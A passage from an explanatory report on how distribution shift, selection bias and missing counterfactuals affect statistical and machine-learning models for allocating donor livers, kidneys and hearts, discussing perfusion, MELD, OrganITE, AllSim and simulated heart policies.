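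Perfusion makes the model wrong. A centre that refused every liver with a predicted risk above 15% would turn away all the higher-risk livers, although 88% of them would work. But the overall failure rate is 11%, close to the original 12%, so someone who monitored only that rate would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Perfusion and the growth of DCD donation

A liver donated after circulatory death (DCD) goes without oxygen from the time the donor's circulation fails until surgeons cool it. They usually flush it with cold fluid and put it in an icebox, where it can stay for about 8 to 12 hours. Nobody can test how well the liver works while it is cold.

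Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) restores blood flow to the liver before surgeons remove it from the donor. NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, describes the procedure in its draft guidance *In-situ abdominal normothermic regional perfusion to preserve donor livers during retrieval* (2026). Surgeons clamp the aorta to keep blood from the brain, and a machine pumps warm, oxygenated blood through the abdominal organs for about two hours. The liver can recover during this time, and the team can use blood tests to decide whether to accept it.

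Other machines perfuse the liver after removal, either cold or at body temperature. Perfusion at body temperature also lets doctors test the liver. Both approaches can reduce damage, which shifts outcomes, and can give centres a reason to accept livers they would otherwise have refused, which is a policy shift.

Perfusion also changes how travel time affects a liver. Giorgakis and colleagues found that, for DCD livers in the United States, the median time between clamping the donor's aorta and restoring blood flow in the recipient rose from 5.3 hours before September 2021 to 14.5 hours afterwards. A model fitted to the earlier data would treat 14 hours as very dangerous, because livers then spent nearly all of that time on ice. UK centres connect livers to machines only after cold transport to the recipient's hospital, and their median for DCD livers changed little, from 7.6 hours in 2015/16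 to 7.1 in 2024/25. A model would therefore need a different coefficient for this time in each country.

The UK's mix has moved in the same direction, but less far. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation* (2025) records 813 DBD and 200 DCD liver transplants in 2017/18, and 561 and 313 in 2024/25, so the DCD share rose from 20% to 36%. In 2024/25, some form of perfusion was used in 93% of adults' first liver transplants from DCD donors and 32% of those from DBD donors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026), which covers donors of all organs, shows that DCD donors rose from 612 in 2021/22 to 793 in 2025/26, while DBD donors fell from 785 to 636.

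According to a research paper quoted in Human Progress' *DCD Organ Donations Surge in the US*, DCD donors make up about half of all US deceased donors and are medically more complex than before. Among the DCD livers that Giorgakis and colleagues studied, the share from donors aged 60 or over rose from 3.5% to 27.3%.

The UK's use of NRP is about to grow. A 2018 business case for a national service failed to win long-term funding, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Framework and Guidance for New Centres to ANRP* (2026), but the four UK health departments have now funded routine use from April 2026. NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* says that eight of the ten retrieval centres can offer NRP, but only about three use it regularly, and all ten should offer it by 2027. NHSBT estimates that wider use could allow about 150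 more liver transplants a year.

NICE's draft guidance, from July 2026, recommends NRP as an option, and the final version was scheduled for 19 November. NICE had no randomised trials, but the observational studies consistently found results as good as or better than those of cold storage. Separate guidance covers machines that perfuse the liver after removal. Bridge to Life, which makes one of these machines, reports that the final guidance came out on 20 August 2026 and recommends routine NHS funding. NHSBT is also piloting 15 assessment and recovery centres, where staff will perfuse and test organs that might otherwise go unused. If the centres succeed, the British Liver Trust expects up to 200 extra liver transplants a year (*New Pilot Assessment and Recovery Centres could save hundreds of lives*, 2026).

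A model fitted to UK data from 2024/25 would therefore start going out of date almost immediately, and its developers couldn't easily use the trials to correct it. NICE's May draft guidance, *Ex-situ machine perfusion devices to preserve deceased donor livers for transplantation* (2026), explains that trials usually randomise livers after a centre has accepted them, so they can't show how many refused livers a machine would rescue. The studies that NICE prioritised included no separate results for NRP followed by a machine, although 19% of the US DCD livers transplanted since September 2021 had NRP followed by perfusion at body temperature.

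### What the registries leave out

Refitting a model to perfused livers requires knowing which livers were perfused. UK records show whether perfusion took place, but the published preservation time may include hours on a pump, and NHSBT does not adjust for this. Clinical experts told NICE that the registry data do not report outcomes by preservation method.

Giorgakis and colleagues had to infer NRP in the US data, so they assumed it had taken place if at least 40 minutes passed between the withdrawal of treatment and the clamping of the aorta. This rule classifies 101 livers from before September 2021 as NRP alone, although the first US reports of liver transplants after NRP appeared in 2022. Some of those livers may simply have gone a long time without oxygen.

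The rule also affects what a model can learn about warm ischaemia time, the period a liver spends warm with too little blood. In the analysis, each extra minute had practically no effect on survival, which would be surprising for livers without perfusion. But under the definition used, the long times belong almost entirely to livers counted as having had NRP, which were receiving oxygen for much of the interval. A learned policy fitted to these records could treat a long delay as harmless even for a donor who never had NRP.

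The OPTN is adding the missing fields. In March 2025, the fields for whether NRP was used and when it started were still awaiting implementation, and fields for its duration were a later addition (OPTN (2025) working group minutes). *Initial Donor Registration*, the instructions for the US donor form, now includes the start time. In May, the working group considered adding glucose, liver enzymes and blood gases during NRP (OPTN (2025) minutes). For machines outside the body, planners first explored detailed machine data but settled for items such as the type of perfusion and the device, because the full set was complex and duplicated the manufacturers' systems (OPTN (2025)). Even when all these fields are in use, it will be years before anyone can link them to long-term survival.

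Better records won't fully solve the problem for a score like the TBS, which has to rank patients when the liver becomes available. UK centres perfuse livers after accepting them, so the score would have to predict whether the centre will perfuse the liver. In 2024/25, centres used perfusion in anywhere from 23% to 78% of adults' first liver transplants. Suppose perfusion reduces the failure risk of a given kind of liver from 20% to 12%, as in the example, and centres perfuse 32% of such livers. A model without information on which livers will be perfused will predict about 17% for all of them, which is too high for the perfused livers and too low for the rest.

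### Tests on later years and in other countries

Testing a model on held-out patients can miss these changes if those patients come from the same years as the ones used to fit it. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* presents an index that predicts whether centres will leave an offered liver unused. Its developers fitted it by logistic regression to a random 70% of donors from February 2016 to January 2020 and tested it on the other 30%. Between the two sets, the C-statistic fell from 0.780 to 0.717 for livers donated after brain death and from 0.796 to 0.757 for those donated after circulatory death. These falls reflect overfitting, since the donor mix and medical practice were the same in both sets. The developers note that nobody has yet validated the index on outside data, and that the pandemic disrupted the years just after their study.

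The index will probably overestimate non-use of livers from donors with hepatitis C, as its developers acknowledge, because doctors now consider these livers more often. Centres in their data used only 12 of 94, so the index gives a healthy 20-year-old DCD donor a 16% risk of non-use without the virus and 83% with it. The developers expect little harm to the rest of the index, which is reasonable because the infection is rare. Perfusion is a bigger threat because it could change the effects of common factors such as donor age.

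NHSBT's published counts allow a rough check on later years:

| | 2021/22 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| DCD donors | 612 | 727 |
| DCD liver transplants | 194 | 313 |
| DCD liver transplants per 100 donors | 32 | 43 |
| DBD donors | 785 | 676 |
| DBD liver transplants | 629 | 561 |
| DBD liver transplants per 100 donors | 80 | 83 |

A model that matched the rate at which centres used DCD livers in 2021/22 would have predicted about 230 transplants in 2024/25, roughly 80 too few. The pandemic alone doesn't explain the earlier rate, because centres used 31% of the DCD livers in the data used to develop the index. Healthier donors don't explain the rise either, since NHSBT's safety lead writes in the bulletin by Manas that donors are getting older and have more illnesses. Manas credits the high use of organs to both perfusion and the doctors hospitals appointed to promote organ use, so even complete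 data on perfusion wouldn't account for the whole change.

NICE says that 58% of 727 DCD livers went unused in 2024/25, but 727 is NHSBT's count of DCD donors, and the same guidance elsewhere gives 433 donated adult livers. A model that predicts whether a donor's liver will reach a patient needs a different baseline from one that predicts whether a retrieved liver will. Confusing the two would create what looks like a very large shift.

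Moving a model between countries combines all three kinds of shift. UKELD, fitted to British patients, outperformed MELD on the British list. In the original MELD formula, the coefficient of log bilirubin is 0.378, so doubling a patient's bilirubin raises the predicted death rate by 30%. In one version of Eurotransplant's refit of MELD, the same change almost doubles the rate. The difference isn't due only to geography, because the two models adjust for different things and the refit also corrects for patients who left the list for a transplant.

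Some coefficients reflect the waiting list more than the disease. In the British index, a liver from a donor with blood type AB has about four times the odds of going unused as one from a type O donor. Its developers suggest that this is because few patients on the list can take such a liver, since only 2% have type AB. The liver itself may be excellent, and the coefficient would be wrong in a country with a different list or different rules for matching blood types.

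### Changes in patients and the revisions of MELD

Patients have changed along with donors. Drugs that cure most cases of hepatitis C arrived in the mid-2010s, and in 2024/25 the disease was the reason for 10 of 939 adult elective registrations in the UK, compared with 251 for alcohol-related liver disease. Among US recipients of DCD livers, the share with alcohol-related disease rose from 28% to 36% between the two periods that Giorgakis and colleagues compared. The UK's original TBS used the type of liver disease as an input, but its data ended in 2012, so its estimates for hepatitis C were based on patients whom doctors could rarely cure.

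MELD doesn't use the cause of the disease, so its predictions average over the diseases that were common when its developers fitted it. If patients with alcohol-related disease and patients with hepatitis C face different risks at the same blood results, a change in their proportions will change the risk that goes with a score of 25. This looks like an outcome shift to the analyst, even though each patient's prospects may be unchanged and only the mix of causes has changed.

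Changes in recipients' ages can have the same effect. Giorgakis and colleagues estimate that each extra year of a recipient's age raises the death rate after transplantation by 4%, so a recipient who is ten years older has a death rate nearly 50% higher. The median age in their data stayed at 59, so ageing can't explain much of what happened to US DCD recipients. Age mattered more for lungs, where TSAM's outdated patient data included far too few people over 65.

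Shift is only one reason for revising MELD. Its developers originally fitted it to patients having a procedure to relieve pressure in the veins around the liver, a different group from people waiting for a transplant. The United States added sodium in 2016 because low sodium gives information about the risk of death that the first formula missed. MELD 3.0 then added sex and albumin, chiefly to correct the bias against women. Testing the old formula on newer patients every year would not necessarily have exposed that bias, because the bias was there from the start.

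### Reweighting, refitting and invented populations

If only the mix has changed, developers can reweight the old records to resemble the new population. Each record gets the weight

w(x) = share of cases like x now / share of cases like x in the old data

In the example, higher-risk donors get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and standard donors get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average failure rate is 15%, which is correct for the new donor mix before perfusion. After perfusion, the true rate is 11%, but the estimate is still 15% because reweighting uses outcomes recorded before perfusion.

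Reweighting also requires past cases that resemble the new ones. Before September 2021, US surgeons transplanted no DCD livers from donors aged 70 or over, and afterwards they transplanted 266, so reweighting the earlier records cannot show how these livers perform. There were 115 earlier transplants from donors in their sixties, and each would need a weight of about 7 to match these donors' present share. Giorgakis and colleagues describe the early livers as strictly selected, so even the results from those 115 would be too optimistic for the 2,007 that followed.

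Refitting the model to recent outcomes can address an outcome shift, but more recent data cover fewer patients and have shorter follow-up. Refitting also takes time. The UK's refit of the TBS took almost three years and introduced a new fault. If surgeons choose perfusion for the livers that worry them most, a refitted model may make perfusion look harmful. Adding the donor's characteristics to the model helps only to the extent that the registry records what worried the surgeons.

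Developers can also test a policy on a population that doesn't exist yet. COMET-Lung's synthetic patients make this possible for lungs, and developers could use a liver simulator to raise the DCD share to, say, 60% or try several failure rates for perfused livers. In the worked example, a policy that refuses livers above 15% risk switches from refusing half the donors to accepting them as their failure rate falls from the old 20% to the new 12%. A committee that knew this in advance would know to monitor that rate. The method can only test changes that developers think of, and a team in 2016 would have had to think of a sixfold rise in the DCD share and of donors over 70.

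### Control charts and slow outcomes

Once a model is in use, a control chart can compare its predictions with results as they arrive. NHSBT uses CUSUM (cumulative sum) charts, which add up small pieces of evidence instead of waiting for a yearly total. After each transplant the chart moves by

ln(probability of this result if the odds of failure have doubled / probability if they are as expected)

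and it never falls below zero. With an expected failure rate of 12%, each failure adds 0.58 and each success subtracts 0.11, so about five successes cancel one failure. The chart signals when the total crosses a limit. With a limit of 3, chosen here only as an illustration, it would take about 60 transplants on average to detect a true doubling of the odds, and would give a false alarm about once in 600 transplants. In 2024/25 Birmingham carried out 154 elective first liver transplants in adults and Edinburgh 55, so the same problem could take five months to show at one centre and more than a year at the other.

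A chart of this kind detects excess failures, so it would stay near zero if perfusion made results better than the model predicted. A second chart with the opposite weights could detect that improvement, but neither chart would include the livers that centres refused because of the model, whose outcomes cannot be known.

The baseline also has to be up to date. NHS Blood and Transplant revised the baseline and monitoring periods of its charts in March 2025, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). Without such updates, a chart compares today's surgery with outdated results. But each update also treats recent results as normal, so a slow decline can go undetected.

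These methods can only use outcomes that have already happened. The five-year survival figures that NHSBT published in August 2025 cover transplants from April 2016 to March 2020, when most DCD livers were still transported and stored on ice. The TBS predicts survival over five years, and if NRP becomes routine across the UK in 2027, five-year results for that year's patients will not be complete until 2032.

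The US figures suggest why one-year results may not be enough. Among DCD livers transplanted since September 2021, 90.0% of those from donors in their sixties were still working after a year, compared with 91.4% of those from donors under 50. At three years the estimates were 71.3% and 82.9%. The three-year figure for older donors is uncertain (its standard error is 4.4 points) because most of these transplants are too recent for three years of follow-up. Still, a monitoring scheme based on the first year would have found almost no difference. Doctors can look for earlier warnings, such as poor liver function in the first week, but using them in place of survival assumes that early function predicts later failure as it did before perfusion was used, and perfusion may have changed that relationship too.

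## Learning donor and patient matches from past transplants

The priority scores described so far are regressions on inputs that doctors and statisticians chose. Researchers have also applied more flexible machine learning methods to the same registries, hoping to rank patients more accurately or predict how well a particular organ would suit a particular patient. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from simulations.

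### OPOM and the US liver committee

The OPTN's liver committee has considered one such model, the Optimized Prediction of Mortality (OPOM), as an alternative to MELD. Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Development and validation of an optimized prediction of mortality*. OPOM estimates the probability that a patient will die or become unsuitable for a transplant within three months.

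OPOM is a decision tree. It sorts patients into small groups using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blood result exceeds some level. A patient's score is the share of past patients in the same group who died or left the list in that time. Most tree-building methods choose one question at a time, but OPOM uses optimal classification trees, a method that chooses the questions jointly, so it can pick an early question because that question makes later ones more useful.

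*Smart match*, a review of AI in organ allocation, reports that OPOM predicted these outcomes better than MELD, using 1,618,966 observations. Far fewer people have ever joined the US liver list, so each patient must contribute many observations. OPOM's developers also tested it in LSAM, the US registry's liver simulator, and found about 418 fewer deaths for 6,139 transplants. MELD 3.0's developers found 62 fewer deaths in their simulation.

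Part of OPOM's gain in lives saved may come from replacing MELD's exception points rather than from using decision trees. Under MELD, patients with liver cancer get these points because their blood results don't reflect the danger from the tumour. OPOM scores them in the same model as everyone else. If the exception points were too generous, a committee could save some of those lives by keeping MELD and awarding fewer points.

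MELD 3.0 came three years later, and the OPTN approved it instead. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US priority systems, says this was because its formula was easier to verify and understand, and notes that only OPOM's developers had validated OPOM. The two reviews disagree on OPOM's inputs. *Smart match* includes sex, race, cause of liver failure and waiting time, while the other review mentions only the variables in MELD.

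The committee considered OPOM again when it began designing a points system for livers. On 15 April, it heard presentations on OPOM, MELD and a third model, dynaMELD (OPTN, 2024). In the OPTN minutes for May, one member called MELD and its children's version, PELD, ideal for measuring urgency, given how much complexity the new system would add anyway. The member also found OPOM's handling of cancer "enticing" and wanted the committee to compare it with whatever replaced the exceptions. By that summer's OPTN consultation, the committee had chosen MELD and PELD for the first version. In a response published in HRSA's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*, one respondent asked that any OPOM score for children be based on children's data and first be compared with PELD in simulations.

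OPOM at least had a large dataset and a policy-level simulation. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, a scoping review, found 17 articles that used machine learning to prioritise liver patients. Several reported better accuracy than MELD, but they used small samples or lacked external validation, and the data for one of them included only nine deaths.

### The effect of one organ on one patient

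OPOM predicts what happens without a transplant. A policy that matches organs to patients also has to predict what each organ would do for each patient. Researchers call this the individual treatment effect:

effect of organ o on patient x = expected survival of x with o − expected survival of x with no organ

This is the transplant benefit for one specific organ, which the UK's Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) estimates with Cox regressions. The invented records below show why this benefit is hard to learn.

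| | Liver 1 | Liver 2 | Liver 3 | Liver 4 | No liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 9 years | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Patient 2 | ? | 4 years | ? | ? | ? |
| Patient 3 | ? | ? | 12 years | ? | ? |
| Patient 4 | ? | ? | ? | 1 year | ? |
| Patient 5 | ? | ? | ? | ? | 3 months |

In a table of five transplants, with a row for each patient and a column for each donor, only five of the 25 outcomes are known. Each row has one known outcome, and calculating an effect takes two. The known share shrinks as the registry grows. Xu, Bica and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Matching Representations for Individualized Organ Transplantation Allocation* that n transplants reveal the outcomes of only n of the n² possible pairs. With 14,000 transplants, that is one pair in 14,000.

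An analyst can fill the gaps from similar patients, but only under two assumptions. Berrevoets, Jordon and colleagues (2020), in *OrganITE*, state both for their own system:

- **Overlap.** Every patient had some chance of receiving every kind of organ, so 0 < P(o given x) < 1.
- **Unconfoundedness.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the organ they received was unrelated to how they would have fared with each organ. In other words, nothing unrecorded influenced both the match and the outcome.

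Allocation rules violate the overlap assumption by design, for example by ruling out incompatible blood groups. Xu and colleagues imagine a policy that always gives "red" organs to "blue" patients and "blue" organs to "red" patients. A model could predict those matches perfectly and still be useless for red organs in red patients. Analysts can at least check the data for such gaps.

Unconfoundedness is harder to check. Suppose surgeons give livers from older donors only to patients who look robust, and nobody records how robust a patient looks. Those patients do well, so the model overestimates how safe older livers are. The records would look the same if the livers really were that safe.

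The patient characteristics in OrganITE's experiments on UK data were height, sex and twelve blood results. They left out age and the cause of the liver disease, two obvious factors that could affect both which liver a patient receives and how long the patient lives.

### How OrganITE chooses a patient

OrganITE uses a neural network to predict survival from the patient's and the organ's characteristics. To predict survival without a transplant, it replaces the organ's characteristics with zeros. During training, a second part of the network predicts which of 15 clusters the organ belongs to, using the first part's internal summary of its input. The first part is trained to produce summaries that predict survival well but make the cluster hard to predict. This is meant to stop the network from relying on the old policy's tendency to give certain organs to certain patients.

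This balancing can't correct for unrecorded causes, and it may discard information that predicts survival. Someone also has to choose how strongly to balance. Berrevoets and colleagues say that this choice requires knowing how the old policy worked, because the matches that would show which setting is best never happened.

The system then considers which organs are likely to arrive later. For each waiting patient, it finds the past organ that the network predicts would have given that patient the longest life, and treats it as the patient's ideal. With the settings in the experiments, the score for a new organ is

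total expected life-years if this patient receives it ÷ (distance from the patient's ideal organ × how common that ideal organ is)

A patient whose ideal organ is rare gets higher priority, because a better offer may never come. The UK's TBS has no term for this rarity and scores patients only for the organ available today.

As printed, however, the formula gives the estimated effect very little influence. Its numerator is a total across everyone who is waiting or has had a transplant. If that total is 1,000 years, a patient who would gain eight years raises it to 1,008 and one who would gain two raises it to 1,002, a difference of 0.6%. But a patient whose ideal organ is half as common gets double the score. Once many patients are in the system, distance and rarity would decide almost every ranking.

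### What the OrganITE experiments tested

Berrevoets and colleagues tested the network's predictions on real patients and organs, but calculated survival with a formula so that they knew the outcome of every possible match. The network's normalised error was 0.155 with balancing and 0.185 without it.

This formula makes survival depend only on recorded characteristics and random noise, so unconfoundedness holds by construction. It also multiplies a factor for the patient by a factor for the organ, so the best organ for one patient is the best for all. The test therefore shows that the network can handle a biased record, but it includes no special compatibility between donors and patients for the network to learn.

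The policy test replayed 26 years of UK data on about 19,000 patients, 14,000 of whom had received a transplant. Most of the simulated matches never happened, so a model had to predict their outcomes. Berrevoets and colleagues tried three models for this. The table shows total life-years.

| Source of the missing outcomes | Sickest first | Largest benefit first | OrganITE | OrganITE's lead over benefit |
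|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar past case | 83,198 | 102,303 | 108,217 | 5.8% |
| OrganITE's own network | 84,757 | 105,866 | 107,623 | 1.7% |
| UK-style benefit models | 83,347 | 101,585 | 102,773 | 1.2% |

OrganITE came first every time, but its lead over a benefit ranking varied almost fivefold depending on the model. In each row, the same model supplied the missing outcomes and made the predictions that the policies used to rank patients, so the comparison cannot show how much worse the policies would do if those predictions were wrong. The UK's 2013 simulation had the same weakness.

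Their synthetic test suggests that this loss is large. The benefit ranking achieved 111,228 life-years with the network's predictions but only 81,813 with those of the UK-style models. With the network's predictions, switching from the benefit ranking to OrganITE, which adds a refinement for rare organs, gained just 1%. Accurate predictions therefore mattered far more than that refinement. None of the policies compared was the one in force during those 26 years, so the experiment included no input-output validation either.

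Berrevoets and colleagues also criticise the UK score for ignoring the bias that past allocation creates. This criticism can apply only to the post-transplant model, because NHSBT's statisticians weighted the waiting-list model to account for patients who left the list for a transplant. The OrganITE paper warns that if its assumptions fail, patients could die who would otherwise have lived, and it proposes the system as an aid to doctors, who would make the final decision.

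A successor, OrganSync, is easier to explain to a doctor. Berrevoets, Alaa and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Queueing Policies for Organ Transplantation Allocation using Interpretable Counterfactual Survival Analysis*, group organs into types and keep a separate priority queue for each type. To predict how a patient would do with a given type, OrganSync uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of past patients chosen to resemble the new one. A doctor can look up those patients and judge whether the comparison is fair. The paper reports more life-years and fewer deaths than under other policies, and introduces a simulator for testing allocation policies. According to their code page, the software is for research and not for use in practice.

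### Who is missing from transplant records

Even a model with every relevant input would learn from a selected group of people. Schnellinger, Cantu and colleagues studied this problem in the lung allocation score that the United States used until 2023 (*Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models*, 2021). The score was a patient's predicted survival over a year after a transplant minus twice their predicted survival over a year on the waiting list, and selection affects both predictions.

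The waiting-list prediction is affected by censoring, since patients drop out of the data when they receive a transplant. The post-transplant model is fitted only to people who survived until suitable lungs arrived and ranked high enough to get them, but the score applies it to everyone on the list.

The usual correction weights each transplanted patient by one divided by their probability of being transplanted. Suppose 100 healthier patients and 100 sicker patients are waiting for lungs. Ten of the healthier patients receive lungs and nine survive the year, while 80 of the sicker patients receive lungs and 56 survive.

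| | Healthier | Sicker | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Transplanted | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Alive after a year | 9 (90%) | 56 (70%) | 65 (72%) |
| Weight per transplanted patient | 10 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted survivors | 90 | 70 | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Survival in the raw data was 72%, but if all 200 had received lungs, 80% would have survived. The correction is fragile because each healthier recipient represents ten people, so one more death among them would lower the estimate from 80% to 75%. Weighting also needs some recipients in every group, so Schnellinger and colleagues left out patients who rarely find a match, such as those with antibodies against more than 90% of donors.

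The weights and models were fitted to patients listed from 2010 to 2013 and tested on those listed in 2016 and 2017. The weights could use information that the score did not, notably geography. The table shows each model's discrimination for one-year survival in the later group.

| | Existing score | Weighted version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list model | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.057 (−0.004 to 0.122) |
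| Post-transplant model | 0.540 | 0.570 | 0.030 (0.003 to 0.058) |

The waiting-list model improved more, but that improvement is less certain. The post-transplant model still performed close to chance after weighting. It was also tested only on people who had received lungs, so the test couldn't show whether predictions had improved for patients who didn't receive lungs under the old policy.

Patients with very high or very low scores kept similar scores, but many scores in the middle dropped. Most of the change arose because the weighted model tended to predict longer survival on the waiting list. By contrast, correcting for transplantation raised estimated mortality among Eurotransplant's liver patients. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the existing lung score already included a simpler correction. Schnellinger and colleagues re-ranked patients on 712 dates when organs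 became available but didn't simulate transplants or deaths, so the effect on survival is unknown. The weights also can't account for people whom hospitals never put on the waiting list.

### AllSim

After OrganSync, some of the same researchers worked on how to test allocation policies. In *AllSim*, a 2023 paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Berrevoets, Jarrett and colleagues observe that researchers build a new simulator for nearly every study of a new policy. They offer a shared simulator that learns its parts from historical data and lets testers change them.

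| Part of the simulator | Learned from records? | What the tester can change |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients and donors arrive | Optionally | The rate for each type, and how it changes over time |
| Their characteristics | Yes | The mix of types |
| Who receives each organ | No | The policy under test |
| What happens to each patient | Yes, by a counterfactual model | The model |
| The measure of success | No | Anything that can be calculated from the simulated records |

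This flexibility makes it easy to test policies under distribution shift. In one experiment with US liver data up to 2019, Berrevoets and colleagues halved the donor supply partway through to imitate the pandemic. In another, patients grew older while donors grew younger, and average survival fell under all three policies tested. MELD and a version that includes sodium both did better than first come, first served.

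To check realism, they compared three years of simulated donors with real ones and found a close match in age and body mass index. They did not compare simulated deaths, transplants or survival with the historical record, although a committee would want those results. They treat arrivals as independent of the old policy, which is only roughly true. Hospitals may list different patients when the rules change, and some new registrations are people whose earlier transplant failed. The simulator also doesn't model whether organ offers are accepted, so every organ goes to the patient the policy selects.

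The most serious limitation is that the outcomes in the experiments came from OrganITE, as the appendix by Berrevoets and colleagues states. AllSim calls such outcome estimates unbiased, but this is true only if OrganITE's assumptions hold. Running more simulations adds no information about matches that doctors never made.

Errors in the model can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients would each gain exactly five years from a liver, and the model's estimates are off by a random amount, typically about a year. The highest estimate will be about 7.5 years on average. If a policy picks the patient with that estimate and the simulator uses the same estimates, it will record a gain of 7.5 years, but the patient will gain five. This error can grow as a learned policy gets better at finding high estimates.

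AllSim is therefore more useful for rejecting policies than for approving them. A policy that does badly when donors grow scarce, even when the model used to simulate outcomes favours it, is probably not worth developing further. A policy that does well still needs evidence from outside the simulator. According to the AllSim paper, an expert, or in some cases a clinical trial, would have to verify any finding.

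### Learned routing of kidney offers

More recent work has moved from choosing the best recipient to finding any centre that will accept the organ. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted, and many deteriorate while one centre after another refuses them.

One remedy is to offer a kidney to several centres at once and give it to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. *A Simulation-Optimization Framework To Improve The Organ Transplantation Offering System* (2022) used simulation to set a batch size for each category of organ. Berry, Görgülü and Tunç (2025), in *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers*, instead predict how many offers each kidney will need. Using data on 16,408 donors from 2018 and 2019, they project that batches of the predicted size would cut the average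 delay from 17.37 hours to 1.59.

That figure is probably optimistic. The model's inputs include averages over the patients offered each kidney, such as their time on dialysis. If these averages cover every recorded offer, they reflect how far down the list the offers went, which nobody knows yet during a live match run. The projection also can't show how doctors would respond to more simultaneous offers, many of them for kidneys that a higher-ranked patient will take, and Berry and colleagues themselves warn of decision fatigue.

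Refusals are hard to predict under any new policy, as the earlier simulators showed. *Causal Explanation-Guided Learning for Organ Allocation*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, proposes learning from the reasons centres record when they refuse an organ. For instance, if a centre cites the donor's age, it would presumably have been more willing to accept a similar kidney from a younger donor. The recorded reason gives the direction of this counterfactual change but not its size.

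The most ambitious routing study addresses out-of-sequence allocation, the practice that HRSA has been trying to reduce. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predict the probability p that a centre will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence at 1 and the cost of needlessly bypassing patients at β. Leaving the sequence is then the cheaper choice when

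p < 1 / (1 + β)

The paper uses β = 0.5, which makes the threshold two-thirds. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance would therefore bypass the patients at the top of the list. The choice of β is a value judgement, and a committee might well choose a different value.

The system makes its recommendation using two sets of readable rules, such as "if the donor index is above 90 and the biopsy shows scarring, leave the sequence". A rule counts only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. If the two sets conflict, or neither is certain enough, the system defers to a person. In a test on 21,574 held-out kidneys, it resolved 93.5% of cases and deferred the rest to a more complex model, which stood in for the human reviewer.

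The system flagged 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys of reasonable quality (70%). It also flagged about 2,400 of the kidneys that centres had accepted within 100 offers (17%). Pollack and colleagues write that at least 1,920 patients could have received a good organ, but a flagged kidney still has to be placed, and their system doesn't choose where it should go. They also excluded donors whose kidneys had left the normal sequence, so the data contain no examples of the action that the system recommends. Because of this complete failure of overlap, the data can't be used to estimate how many flagged kidneys would have been transplanted.

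The training data and the held-out kidneys both came from 2016–2019 and 2023–2025. Some rules apply only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so they will never apply to a new one.

Because the rules were readable, an AI agent could compare 113 of them with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Centres often refuse these donors' kidneys, but recent studies suggest that they can work well, so the agent proposed keeping them in the normal sequence. However, the rules predict whether centres will accept a kidney, and evidence that it would work changes that prediction only if centres act on it. Until they do, following the agent's advice could leave more of these kidneys unused.

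## Heart allocation policies trained in a simulator

Since December 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Medical University of South Carolina have written three papers in which they simulate US heart allocation and optimise policies inside the simulator. They estimate that a learned policy would gain more than twice as many life-years from donor hearts as the current rules do. The OPTN is reviewing those rules and considering a points score for hearts like the one it uses for lungs.

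### The six-status system of 2018

The current policy took effect on 18 October 2018 and replaced three levels of urgency with six. Status 1 is the most urgent and status 6 the least. A patient's status depends partly on treatment, such as whether a machine is supporting the heart.

The match software sorts patients into 68 tiers by status, distance from the donor and blood type. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) list the tiers in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*. Status 1 patients within 500 nautical miles of the donor come first, followed by status 2 patients within 500 miles, status 3 patients within 250, and then status 1 patients further away. A status 3 patient 200 miles from the donor therefore gets the offer before a status 1 patient 600 miles away. Within a tier, the patient who has waited longest goes first.

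*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the 2018 change reduced deaths on the waiting list. It also quotes a 2020 critique by Supriya Shore and colleagues, who objected that many patients at the highest risk before a transplant also have the highest mortality after one. The tiers do not account for survival after the transplant. Shore and colleagues wanted a score that combined both risks.

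They also complained that status partly reflects doctors' choices. When a patient's heart suddenly can't pump enough blood, a doctor can use drugs or a temporary pump, and the pump gives the patient a higher status. Shore and colleagues expected pump use to rise as a result.

### Ranking patients by predicted gain

The simulator of Anagnostides and colleagues has three fitted parts.

| Prediction | Method | Training examples | Inputs | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) |
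|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a centre accepts the heart | Boosted decision trees | 756,299 | 100 | 0.895 |
| How long the new heart lasts | Cox model | 60,055 | 120 | 0.600 |
| Survival on the waiting list | Cox model | 120,282 | 30 | 0.726 |

The "myopic" policy gives each heart to the compatible patient with the largest predicted gain. Gain here means transplant benefit, as in the UK liver score but without the five-year limit. If no compatible patient has a positive gain, the heart goes unused. The policy is myopic because it ignores the hearts that will arrive later.

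They ran this policy and the current one on the first three months of 2019. They also tried two small changes to the current policy: skipping transplants with a negative predicted gain, and ranking patients within a tier by predicted gain instead of waiting time. The table shows predicted life-years gained.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 932 | 1,081 | 1,039 |
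| Skipping negative gains | 1,151 | 1,289 | 1,380 |
| Ranking by gain within tiers | 952 | 1,257 | 1,149 |
| Both changes | 1,236 | 1,523 | 1,588 |
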